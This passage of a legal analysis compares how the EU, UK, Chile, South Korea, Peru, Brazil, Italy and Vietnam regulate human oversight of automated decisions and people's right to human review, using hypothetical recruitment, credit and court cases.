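CEN and CENELEC are working on a European standard for human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, covers several of these open points, with clauses on the time available to react, on overloaded overseers, and on cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible. The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for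 it, so its drafters evidently did not think awareness was enough.

The draft treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. It also addresses when providers can leave measures to deployers and how much risk may remain, which could restrain a provider that wants to rely on instructions for everything. For biometric systems, it covers technical ways to block unreviewed matches and keep the reviewers independent. A second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict may simply agree with it.

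Public consultation on the draft oversight standard ran in Germany until 7 October 2026. In 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up AI standards (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If the response to a draft is positive, they skip the final vote and deal with comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, the first edition could contain faults that people pointed out in the consultation. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is also mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The supermarket chain may therefore find little in it about how many recruiters to hire.

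The European Commission could help employers more. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk, and it plans separate guidelines on the requirements for those systems and on the duties of providers and deployers.

### Who answers for a missed error

Suppose the recruiter opens the CV of the woman in 412th place, compares it with the extracted data, and still overlooks the missing column. The AI Act imposes no fine on her, because its duties fall on the provider and the employer. Article 14 contains no rule leaving ultimate responsibility with human operators, although *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* reads it that way. AESIA assigns final responsibility to the people at the provider and the deploying organisation, but this does not settle how to divide it between them.

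One missed error does not prove that either company broke the law. The provider is in breach if the interface made the mistake practically impossible to see, and the employer is if it appointed someone without adequate training, authority or support. If both companies met these duties and the applicant lost her chance of the job because the recruiter was careless, there may be no breach of the Act.

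*Humanwashing* (2026), a paper on token oversight, cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone". In Elish's account, a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The recruiter with one afternoon to review nine hundred applications is in this position if her employer disciplines her for the mistake.

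EU law on compensation offers the applicant little help. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost job. She would have to rely on national law, or on discrimination law if the parser's mistakes affected a protected group more than others.

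### Which parts of Recital 27 became duties

The EU AI Act turns only the control and oversight part of the principle in Recital 27 into a detailed duty. Articles 14 and 26 specify who must make oversight possible and what overseers must be able to do, but only for high-risk systems.

Neither article has a separate duty to respect dignity. Article 14 can still cover it, because oversight is supposed to protect fundamental rights and the Charter counts dignity among them. Pavlidis argues that fundamental rights work as "legal thresholds" throughout the Act and that its other rules have to be interpreted in light of them. This is convincing for risk management, where providers must identify and reduce risks to those rights. It is harder to apply to the recruiter's screen, because a provider can test whether an override works but has no comparable test of whether software treats nine hundred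 applicants as more than data.

Other parts of the Act give personal autonomy some protection. They ban certain manipulative techniques and require that people be told when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them. Article 14, however, concerns the overseer's power. It lets the recruiter reject the software's ranking, but it doesn't let the applicant choose whether software ranks her, or require anyone to consider her own account of her experience.

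Neither article includes the idea that a tool should serve people. Suppose the chain sets the software to favour applicants who live close enough to come in at an hour's notice. The recruiters understand this setting and could override any score, but they don't because their employer wants this ranking. The system can still meet every requirement of Article 14. The Act leaves the question of whether the system serves applicants to employment and discrimination law.

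## The right of an affected person to human intervention

The woman in 412th place may have a better claim under data protection law than under the AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires the software company to make oversight of the ranking possible, and Article 26 requires the supermarket chain to appoint someone to do it, but neither gives her the right to have a person read her CV. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives some people that right.

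A duty to supervise applies to the whole system, while a right to human intervention applies to one person's case. The chain owes the duty whether or not any applicant complains, and can meet it by checking samples, tracking error rates and stopping the software when something goes wrong. An applicant usually has to ask for human intervention before it happens.

Suppose an analyst at the chain finds the fault in the parser a month later and has it fixed. This oversight helps future applicants, but nobody has to reopen the woman's application, and the job has gone to someone else. Now suppose an online lender doesn't supervise its software, but a trained employee will reconsider any refusal on request. If the software wrongly refuses 500 people in a year and one in twenty objects, the employee can correct 25 mistakes. The other 475 people still have no loan, and the lender may never learn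 that all the mistakes had the same cause.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who get work through apps such as Uber's, combines the duty of human oversight with the right to human intervention. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Companies must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, and only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can also demand an explanation of such decisions and request a review, and the company must answer the request within two weeks.

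### When Article 22 of the GDPR applies

Article 22 of the GDPR grew out of a similar rule in the EU's 1995 data protection directive. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit, for example, has legal effects. A recital lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention as examples of decisions the rule covers. An advertisement for shoes would normally not have a significant enough effect.

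EU regulators and the Court of Justice treat Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition on solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, although its wording suggests a right that people have to invoke. A company that makes such a decision without a justification the article allows breaks the law even if the person never objects.

The company can justify the automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Regulators read "necessary" strictly, but their guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one vacancy may have to use software for the first sift. The supermarket chain would struggle to make the same argument, because it received only 900 applications, which a recruiter could read in 45 hours.

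Even with a justification, the company must provide safeguards. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. For sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, the company also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The company normally has one month to respond to a request, and authorities can fine breaches up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover.

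Software alone rejected 850 applicants, and the recruiter chose among the fifty whose names she looked at. The chain will say that a recruiter chose whom to hire, but a regulator would probably treat the 850 rejections as automated. The woman could then ask for a person to look at her CV, and that person would see the forklift licence.

She has this right only because no person looked at her CV before the decision was made. If the recruiter had opened it and carelessly missed the second column, the decision would have been a human one, and she would have no right to human intervention under Article 22. The article covers only decisions made without human involvement, so bad human decisions have to be challenged under other laws.

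### When a credit score is itself a decision

A company can try to avoid Article 22 by having one firm do the calculation and another make the decision. The Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in the case of SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores estimating how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and delete wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal how it weighted the factors. It said that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions themselves. The data protection authority took no action against SCHUFA, and the applicant went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

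In its judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court examined each condition of Article 22. It held that "decision" includes calculating the probability of someone's future behaviour. The calculation was automated, and it was profiling, meaning the use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person. The Court relied on the German judges' finding that a poor score leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. It concluded that a score with that much influence affects the person significantly, even though another company sends the refusal.

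The Court also reasoned that, on SCHUFA's reading, the agency would owe the applicant no information about the logic behind its score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not supply that information because it did not have it. To close this gap, the Court ruled that an automated score is a decision under Article 22 where a third party "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract.

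The agency therefore needs its own justification. It usually has no contract with the applicant, so the contract exception is difficult to use. The Court left the German judges to decide whether a German statute on scoring was a valid authorisation.

There is no numerical threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores clearly does so, but a bank that treats the score as one factor among ten and refuses 60 of them might not. Because a clerk could sign every letter at either bank, the test depends on how the clerk uses the score, which an applicant cannot easily find out.

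### What an explanation has to contain

People find it hard to use a right to contest a decision if they don't know the reasons for it. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in the recital on Article 22, and lawyers argued for years about whether people had a right to one. The Court of Justice found a firmer basis for that right in Article 15, which gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

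The case, decided on 27 February 2025, concerned a mobile phone contract in Austria worth ten euros a month. The operator refused a customer because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not afford it. She wanted to know how the company had reached this conclusion, and the company argued that its method was a trade secret.

The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because few people could use either to find a mistake. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might write that she would have passed without two unpaid bills from 2021, and if she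 had in fact paid them, she would know what to contest.

The Court held that a company invoking a trade secret must show the information to the authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law cannot require that the trade secret always prevail.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain a clear explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

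Article 86 of the AI Act, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. A job applicant whose CV was ranked by software and then read by a recruiter could therefore ask how the ranking influenced the recruiter, which she cannot do under Article 22. Article 86 is narrower in that it gives no right to have a human reconsider the decision and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same explanation. Because it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, it will probably be of little use before those rules start to apply in December 2027.

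### Two hundred scores a day

Whether a decision is "solely" automated often depends on one employee. Suppose a bank clerk receives 200 loan applications a day, each with a score and a recommendation, and approves the recommendations. In a seven-hour day, she has about two minutes for each application.

In guidelines revised in 2018, EU regulators said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement, for example by having an employee routinely apply automatic profiles without any actual influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office asks for much the same in its guidance on AI and data protection, and adds that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation and consider other factors. It warns that decisions may count as solely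 automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

Under these tests for meaningful human involvement, a clerk has to consider all the relevant data and so needs enough time to read it, although the guidelines set no minimum time.

| Test | The clerk fails if | The clerk passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | She can only propose a change, and her manager rarely agrees | She can grant a loan against the score, up to a set amount |
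| Competence | She was trained to use the screen but not to assess credit | She knows what raises and lowers a score and where it tends to go wrong |
| Information | She sees a score and a coloured light | She sees the applicant's income, debts and any explanation he sent |
| Time | She has two minutes for every file | She has long enough to read the files that need judgement |
| Influence | She has never changed a result and cannot say why | She changes some results, or can explain why she left them alone |

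A bank clerk who has only a score, a coloured light and two minutes to review an application is not meaningfully involved in the decision. The bank's refusals are therefore solely automated, and each refused applicant can demand that a person reconsider.

The bank could fix this without hiring anyone. If 150 of the 200 recommendations are approvals and the clerk spends twenty seconds on each, she has more than seven minutes for each of the 50 refusals. That is enough time to read a payslip and notice that the software missed a second income, but probably not enough to review three years of accounts from a self-employed applicant. How often she changes recommendations would be useful evidence, but a low rate, such as one refusal overturned in a hundred, is ambiguous because the system may be accurate.

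Amsterdam's court of appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber in 2023. The company had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and told the court that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that the employees' role was little more than a symbolic act, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. A company that relies on human reviewers must therefore be able to prove what they do.

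Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so when a bank makes its clerk's review meaningful, applicants lose their right under the article to human intervention after a refusal. Most applicants still benefit, since a proper review before the refusal helps them more than a right that few people use. But an applicant whose file the clerk misread is worse off than after a fully automated refusal, which would have given them that right.

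### How the United Kingdom loosened the rule

The UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so the regulators' test has become part of the statute. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling.

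The larger change is that companies no longer need one of the three justifications for most decisions. They can automate on almost any ground that data protection law accepts for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. The prohibition still applies to decisions that use sensitive data. In every other case, the company must inform people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

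Credit agencies gain the most from the UK's approach. They have no contract with the people they score and rarely ask for their consent, so in the EU they need a law that authorises their scores if lenders draw strongly on them. In the UK, they could rely on their legitimate interests, as long as they offer the required safeguards.

The government argued that companies found the old rule confusing and were avoiding automation that would benefit their customers. This argument has some merit, because a prohibition that depends on whether a human took part gives companies a reason to add a clerk who approves everything, and the new rule weakens that incentive. The European Commission, which knew about the change, also renewed its finding in December 2025 that UK law protects personal data adequately.

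Critics such as the Open Rights Group replied that the Act moves the burden from companies to individuals. Under a prohibition, a company has to justify automating a decision beforehand, whereas under the Act the person affected has to read the notice, understand that software made the decision, and make the effort to object. Critics also disliked a power for ministers to specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful human involvement. A minister under pressure to cut costs could use it to classify a cursory review as meaningful.

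The critics have the better argument about people who never complain, but the two systems differ little for those who do, since both lead to a human review. How much protection the Act removes therefore depends on how many people use the right. A regulator could find out by requiring companies to report how many requests they receive and how often a reviewer changes the result.

The EU is considering a smaller change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which companies may automate a decision, rather than as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. Automation could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision, so the supermarket chain's claim of necessity would no longer fail merely because a person could read the 900 applications in 45 hours. The safeguards would remain. The amendments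 that became law in July 2026 changed the AI Act, not the GDPR. The proposal to rewrite Article 22 is separate and still pending, so the original wording continues to apply.

### Chile's right on paper

Brazil and Chile also have versions of the right. Brazil gives people a right to a review of automated decisions. Chile's Congress created its version in 2024, in a data protection law separate from the AI bill. Article 8 bis of that law, *Ley Núm. 21.719* (Diario Oficial, 2024), gives people the right to object to, and not be subject to, decisions based on automated processing of their data that have legal effects or affect them significantly.

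The exceptions resemble those of the GDPR, but the safeguards are broader. In "all cases" of such decisions, including those that a law authorises, the company or public body must protect the person's right to an explanation, to human intervention, to express her point of view and to request a review. The right to an explanation is written into the article, so Chileans will not need a court to derive it from the rules on access. People also cannot waive their rights, so a bank's terms and conditions cannot exclude a review.

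The Chilean article leaves out the word "solely", so read literally it also covers decisions in which a person took part. An applicant could then demand an explanation and a review even if a bank clerk had examined the file. Some Chilean legal scholars read the article as if the word were there. Its heading, "automated individual decisions", supports this narrower reading, since a decision that a clerk has really made is not automated. The choice between the readings matters a great deal to banks, and the new data protection agency would be the obvious body to give guidance on it.

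Credit scoring will be an early test of this right in Chile. Chilean law already restricts the use of economic and financial data to assessing credit risk. The law firm Alessandri says lenders traditionally thought it was enough for the data to be truthful and objective, and it considers the duty to disclose how a score is built unprecedented in Chile's financial sector. Chile's contract exception covers only contracts between the person and whoever controls the data, so a credit agency with SCHUFA's business model is unlikely to be able to use it.

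None of this is in force yet. The law was due to apply from 1 December 2026. *Chile's data protection law faces delay to October 15, 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the government asked Congress in September for another year and that a Senate committee shortened the delay. On 18 November, 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) reported that Congress had approved the new date of 15 October 2027. The bill was then ready to become law, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). The original date stands until the bill is published in the Diario Oficial, which is the last step.

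The main reason for the delay is that the agency does not exist yet. It should have been operating by 1 June 2026 (Marusic, 2026, *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*), and associations of large companies cited its absence when they called for a postponement. At the end of October, its board still had no members. The president appoints them with the agreement of two-thirds of the senators in office, which makes quick appointments difficult. The government also wanted five members instead of three, because a single absence on a board of three leaves two people to decide, and a second absence stops all decisions.

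The companies' concern about uncertainty is reasonable, as the missing "solely" shows. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) describes the extra time as a chance for companies and public bodies to adapt and for the agency to issue rules, and notes that the bill does not alter the law's substantive duties. But because the state failed to appoint three officials in two years, people who receive automated refusals lose ten and a half months of a right that Congress had already granted. The delay will have achieved little if the agency starts work only shortly before October 2027.

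### What remains if Chile drops the AI principle

The right in Article 8 bis of Ley 21.719 does not depend on the AI bill, so it will still apply from its new date even if Congress accepts the government's substitute amendment and the principle of human intervention and oversight disappears. Devoto (2026) finds similar guarantees of explanation and human review in Chile's recent law on tax compliance, which would give taxpayers some protection from a second source.

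Under the AI bill of 2024, the tenant in Santiago could complain that the chatbot was beyond human control, but nobody had to reopen her application. Under Article 8 bis, she can demand that someone at the letting agency reconsider it, because the chatbot processed her personal data and losing a flat probably affects her significantly. The agency might answer that it needed the chatbot to conclude a contract. This is unconvincing with only forty applicants, and even if a court accepted it, the safeguards would still apply. The employee who reconsidered her application would have to read her remark about the noise and would presumably see that it did not describe a dispute with the neighbours, but could still choose another tenant.

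If the letting agency ignored the tenant, she could complain to the data protection agency, which can impose fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units for the most serious breaches of the data law. The AI bill of 2024 set the same maximum fine, but it included no fine for breaching its principle of human intervention and oversight. Deleting that principle would therefore weaken her protection less than one might expect.

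Other people would lose more without the AI bill. Article 8 bis doesn't require the software company to build an override or the letting agency to check its refusals every week, so the next applicant who mentions noise may get the same answer. Nor does it help people who never learn that software rejected them, or those harmed by a system that uses no personal data, such as one that decides which streets a city repairs first. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's overview of Chilean legislation, the AI bill would also have made the data protection agency responsible for supervising AI systems. Without that role, the agency could examine only a system's processing of personal data. El Mostrador's opinion column *Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026) points out that Chile has rules on data, administration and cybersecurity, but no common duty to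 assess and audit high-risk systems or to disclose when they influence a public decision.

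## Countries that put human oversight into AI statutes

South Korea, Peru, Italy and Vietnam have general AI laws whose articles provide for human oversight, which Chile may now give up. South Korea and Peru require that people can supervise certain systems. Brazil's bill, which has passed the Senate, would let an affected person demand a human reviewer. Italy leaves some decisions to judges, doctors and officials, however good the software is. Vietnam does the same for officials and also places duties on companies.

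### Duties on companies in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its purpose is to protect "human rights and dignity" and strengthen national competitiveness, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Companies that offer high-impact AI must manage its risks, explain its results, protect users, keep records and provide for human oversight.

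Translations of this last duty differ. FPF's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) has "human management and supervision", while Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes a mechanism for "human intervention and supervision". A manager who only reads a monthly report supervises a system without intervening in it. The Korean wording is closer to FPF's version, so a company could argue that such reports are enough, but it would still have to explain how someone can manage a system without being able to change what it does.

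A system is high-impact if it operates in a listed field and could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. The fields include health care, energy, transport, student assessment, hiring, lending, and government decisions that affect the public. Companies can ask the science ministry whether their system qualifies. Under a draft decree that Asia Business Daily reported in November 2025, the ministry would answer within 30 days, and companies would have to publish their supervision measures, apart from trade secrets.

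The duties fall on "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop and supply AI or build another firm's AI into their own products or services, as the lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*. A firm does not become an operator just because its employees use AI for internal work.

This could leave a gap in protection for the woman in 412th place. If the supermarket chain were in Seoul, the software company would have to provide for human supervision of the ranking, because hiring is a listed field. But the chain is probably not an operator, since it only uses the ranking to fill its own posts. South Korea's Act would then not require the chain to give a recruiter the time and authority to correct the ranking, whereas Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires this of employers. She would have to rely on South Korea's data protection law, which since 2024 has let people refuse some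 fully automated decisions.

Businesses disagree about what the rules cover. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries objected that AI for internal use faces the same rules as services for customers. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) quotes a lawyer who found it unclear who bears which duty. Legislators filed nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would add AI that strongly influences job assignments and personnel management to the high-impact list, and another would require operators to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance.

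If an operator neglects supervision, the ministry can investigate and order it to stop or correct the breach. The operator risks a fine only if it disobeys the order. The maximum is 30 million won, or about 20,000 US dollars according to Foley's *South Korea National Assembly Passes New AI Bill*. That is far smaller than the EU's fines, but the order may matter more to an affected person because it can force a company to add an override.

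The ministry is not imposing fines during a grace period that ends in January 2027. In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for an extension because officials had not settled the detailed criteria, and 김 (2026), in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*, reports that smaller firms and start-ups also feel unprepared. But a government agency published practical guidelines on high-impact AI on the day the Act took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The employers' argument is also weaker for supervision than for labelling, because the ministry can fine a company directly for failing to tell users that a service runs on AI, so the company needs to know beforehand what counts as telling them. If a company's supervision falls short, the ministry would issue an order explaining what is wrong before any fine.

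### Trained supervisors in Peru

Peru's AI regulation took effect on the same day as the Korean Act, according to Osterling's *Entra en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). It implements Law 31814 of 2023, which is short and mostly promotes AI, so the duties are in the regulation.

Article 7 of Peru's AI regulation, *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, 2025), makes human supervision a guiding principle for all AI systems within its scope. People must be able to correct, modify or stop these systems. Supervision is also supposed to ensure that a system's decisions are ethical and fair and that its data are accurate and representative, which a person reviewing individual cases could not fully check.

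The specific duty is narrower and covers high-risk systems used in decisions that could have a significant impact in health, education, justice, finance or access to social programmes and basic services. Public bodies and private companies that develop or deploy such systems must set up human supervision. The supervisors must be trained to avoid being biased by the system's results and be able to stop, correct or invalidate its decisions. *IA en el Perú* (2025), by the digital rights group Hiperderecho, counts this duty among the regulation's key measures. On bias, the duty is stricter on paper than the EU's Article 14, under which overseers only have to remain aware of automation bias.

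Those sectors do not include hiring, although the regulation classes recruitment software as high-risk. A Peruvian employer could argue that only the general principle applies when it ranks job applicants.

Peru's regulation also classes a system that endangers people's rights as high-risk if it is highly complex for humans to supervise. By contrast, a system that assesses schoolchildren is not high-risk if it complements the teacher's own assessment without replacing it.

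The government is phasing the duties in. The deadline passed in September 2026 for ministries, Congress and the courts, and for larger companies that use AI in health, education, justice, security and finance. Other sectors have until 2027, 2028 or 2029, small firms get extra time, and the smallest municipalities may choose whether to comply. Public bodies must also assess the impact of a high-risk system before using it, but this is voluntary for private companies.

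The regulation sets no fines of its own. The government's digital secretariat can demand information and send recommendations. It reports noncompliant officials to the Comptroller General and refers suspected rights violations to the competent authority, such as the data protection authority. There may therefore be no authority that can penalize a company that breaches only the supervision duty. A bill in Peru's Congress would make breaches of the law's obligations, principles and duties punishable under each sector's rules. By including principles, it would go further than Chile's 2024 bill.

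### Brazil's argument over the human reviewer

Brazilian politicians have argued since 2018 over whether a review of an automated decision has to involve a person. The data protection law that Congress passed that year let people request a review "by a natural person" of decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2018, before the law took effect, President Michel Temer removed those words by provisional decree. In 2019 Congress passed a softer version of the human review requirement, which would have let the data protection authority consider a company's size. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, arguing that it would make many companies' business models, especially start-ups', unworkable and would interfere with credit analysis. Congress let the veto stand.

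Brazilians therefore have a right to a review, but not necessarily by a human. A bank that refuses a loan can run the application through software again. If it uses the same model and the same data, it will probably get the same answer.

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would restore human involvement. As introduced, its principles include "self-determination and freedom of decision and choice" and, as a separate item, human participation and "effective human supervision" (Senado Federal, *PL 2338/2023*, 2023). This separates human agency from human oversight more clearly than the EU's recital does. Even the industry federation of Minas Gerais, FIEMG (2025), praised the emphasis on human participation.

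The original bill let anyone significantly affected by an AI decision request human intervention or review, unless the operator could prove that this was impossible. If a decision was hard to reverse or endangered life, a human had to make the final determination. The Senate's version gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of technological development. The reference to technological development could weaken that right. A lender could argue that its model is so good that a human reviewer would add nothing, which would bring back the machine review that followed the veto.

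The bill would bind developers, distributors and deployers. Fines could reach 50 million reais per infringement, with a ceiling of 2% of turnover for companies. The Senate's version would also ban systems that "select and attack targets without human intervention", as Vilela notes.

Brazil's Senate passed the AI bill on 10 December 2024 after receiving nearly 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). It sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The Chamber set up a special committee, the Comissão Especial sobre o PL 2338/2023, whose *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled hearings from June to September 2025, followed by a report and a committee vote. Any amendments by the deputies would have to go back to the Senate.

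### Decisions that Italy reserves to people

The EU AI Act already applies in Italy, so the Italian Parliament had little room to add duties for companies. Article 3 of Law 132, Parlamento italiano's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), calls for human oversight and intervention and for respect for people's "decision-making power". It also rules out any obligations for AI systems beyond those of the EU Act, but the law does reserve a set of decisions for people.

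In health care, AI may support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but the decision always remains with doctors. A new national platform may offer them only non-binding suggestions. This rule would protect the patient who is fortieth on the waiting list when a doctor chooses her treatment, but it may not cover her place on the list, because a hospital could call that an administrative matter. The law also forbids discriminatory criteria for access to care, but that ban does not cover an overlooked biopsy.

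In Italy's public administration, AI may only support officials, and the person who decides remains solely responsible for the result. A city clerk who approves two hundred housing refusals without reading them is therefore answerable for every one. The law also requires public offices to train staff and organise the responsible use of AI, but provides no additional money for this.

Lawyers, architects and other professionals may use AI only for supporting tasks, and their own intellectual work must predominate. They must also tell clients which AI systems they use.

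These provisions cover any AI system, high-risk or not, and apply to whoever makes the decision, not the company that sold the software. They carry no fines of their own. People would instead cite a breach to challenge the decision, for example in an appeal or a malpractice claim, or in disciplinary proceedings against the official.

### Human authority in Vietnam

Vietnam's AI law passed the National Assembly on 10 December 2025 and took effect on 1 March 2026. In the government's translation (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Article 4 provides that AI "shall serve humans and shall not replace human authority and responsibility". People must keep oversight of "all decisions and actions" of AI systems and be able to intervene in them. A newspaper's translation (SGGP, *Vietnam enters new era with human-centered AI law*) uses the stronger term "human control" instead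 of "human oversight".

Read literally, the article on human oversight in Vietnam's AI law covers every AI system, even a spam filter. VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework* paraphrases the science minister as describing a narrower aim, that humans must keep ultimate responsibility in critical social matters. The law's specific duties fit the minister's description better, because they apply only to high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and intervene, and must have this checked before release, in some cases by an outside body. Deployers must ensure that people can still intervene during use. A supermarket chain in Hanoi would therefore have its own duty if its software were high-risk, unlike a chain in Seoul.

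Vietnam also prohibits "obstructing, disabling, or falsifying" the human oversight mechanisms its law requires. Disabling covers a manager who removes the stop button because it slows work. Falsifying could cover an office that records a human review for every case when its staff only click through the cases. Under most oversight laws, an authority has to show that such a review was inadequate, but in Vietnam it could try to show that the record was false, which is easier to prove from timestamps.

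Article 27 applies the principle of human authority to the state. AI systems may not replace the authority and responsibility of officials who make decisions under the law, and those officials must review the results they use. Before using AI that significantly affects rights, agencies must also report how they ensure oversight. These rules protect the official's position at least as much as the citizen's. Members of the public can learn in general terms how a high-risk system works, but the law gives them no right to have a person reconsider their case.

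People harmed by a high-risk system have a strong claim to compensation. The deployer must pay for the damage even if everyone followed the rules, and can then try to recover the money from the provider. A patient, for example, would not have to prove that the hospital supervised its software badly. The exceptions are damage that the victim caused entirely and on purpose, and force majeure or an emergency.

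Other breaches can lead to administrative or criminal penalties, but the law lets the government set the details of the administrative penalties. Companies with systems that were already running in March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance.

### A court that wants AI to draft judgments

Suppose a civil court has 8,000 rent disputes waiting and buys software that reads each file and drafts a complete judgment. In one case, a tenant argues that his landlord agreed by telephone to lower the rent, and a witness confirms this on page 40 of the file. The draft leaves the witness out and orders the tenant to pay 6,000 euros. The judge, who has ten minutes for each file, reads the draft, finds it well written and signs it.

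The software would probably count as high-impact under South Korea's AI Basic Act. The Act's list of high-impact uses does not name courts, but it covers assessments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations. The supplier would therefore have to provide for human supervision, and a screen on which the judge can edit or reject the draft might satisfy the ministry. A court that only uses the software is probably not an operator, so the Act would not bind the judge. The tenant would have to rely on an appeal and on his constitutional right to a trial by judges.

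Peruvian law would also require the court to train the judge to resist the draft's influence and to ensure that she can invalidate it. The court's deadline for doing so has passed. But the regulation does not address how much time she has to review the draft, so even a trained judge with full power over it could miss something on page 40 if she had only ten minutes.

The Brazilian bill would let the tenant ask for human review if the software counted as high-risk. The court would answer that a human had already decided, and he could appeal in any case. The right would help him more if the court let software issue judgments without a judge. Under a 2025 resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice, a judge who uses generative AI must already check its text and remains fully responsible for the decision.

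In Vietnam, Article 4 requires the judge to preserve human authority, and the court must keep intervention possible if the system is high-risk. It is less certain that she must review the draft under Article 27, which covers state management and public services, because a court could argue that judging is neither.

Italy has the most direct answer. Article 15 of Law 132 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. It does not forbid using software to draft a ruling. If the judge reads the file, decides who should win and tells the software why, the software only writes up her decision. In the tenant's case, the judge issued the ruling by signing it, but the software assessed the evidence when it left out the witness, which on a natural reading breaches Article 15.

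Italy's justice ministry may regulate AI that organises court services or simplifies judicial work. Summarising a case file may seem to qualify, but a summary that omits relevant material can affect the judge's decision. Palmirani (2026) argues that administrative tasks are hard to separate cleanly from decision-making and increasingly erode it. Campo and Gaston (2026) nevertheless sort the tasks of staff who assist Italian judges into those that software can largely do, those that need mixed supervision and those that nobody should automate, such as critical assessment. A court could use a list like this to let software compile the dates and payments in a rent dispute but not summarise the testimony.

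The reservation also does not cover police work, as Flick points out in *Intelligenza artificiale e processo*. In a criminal case, software could therefore influence which evidence reaches the file, even if the judge then assesses that evidence entirely by herself.

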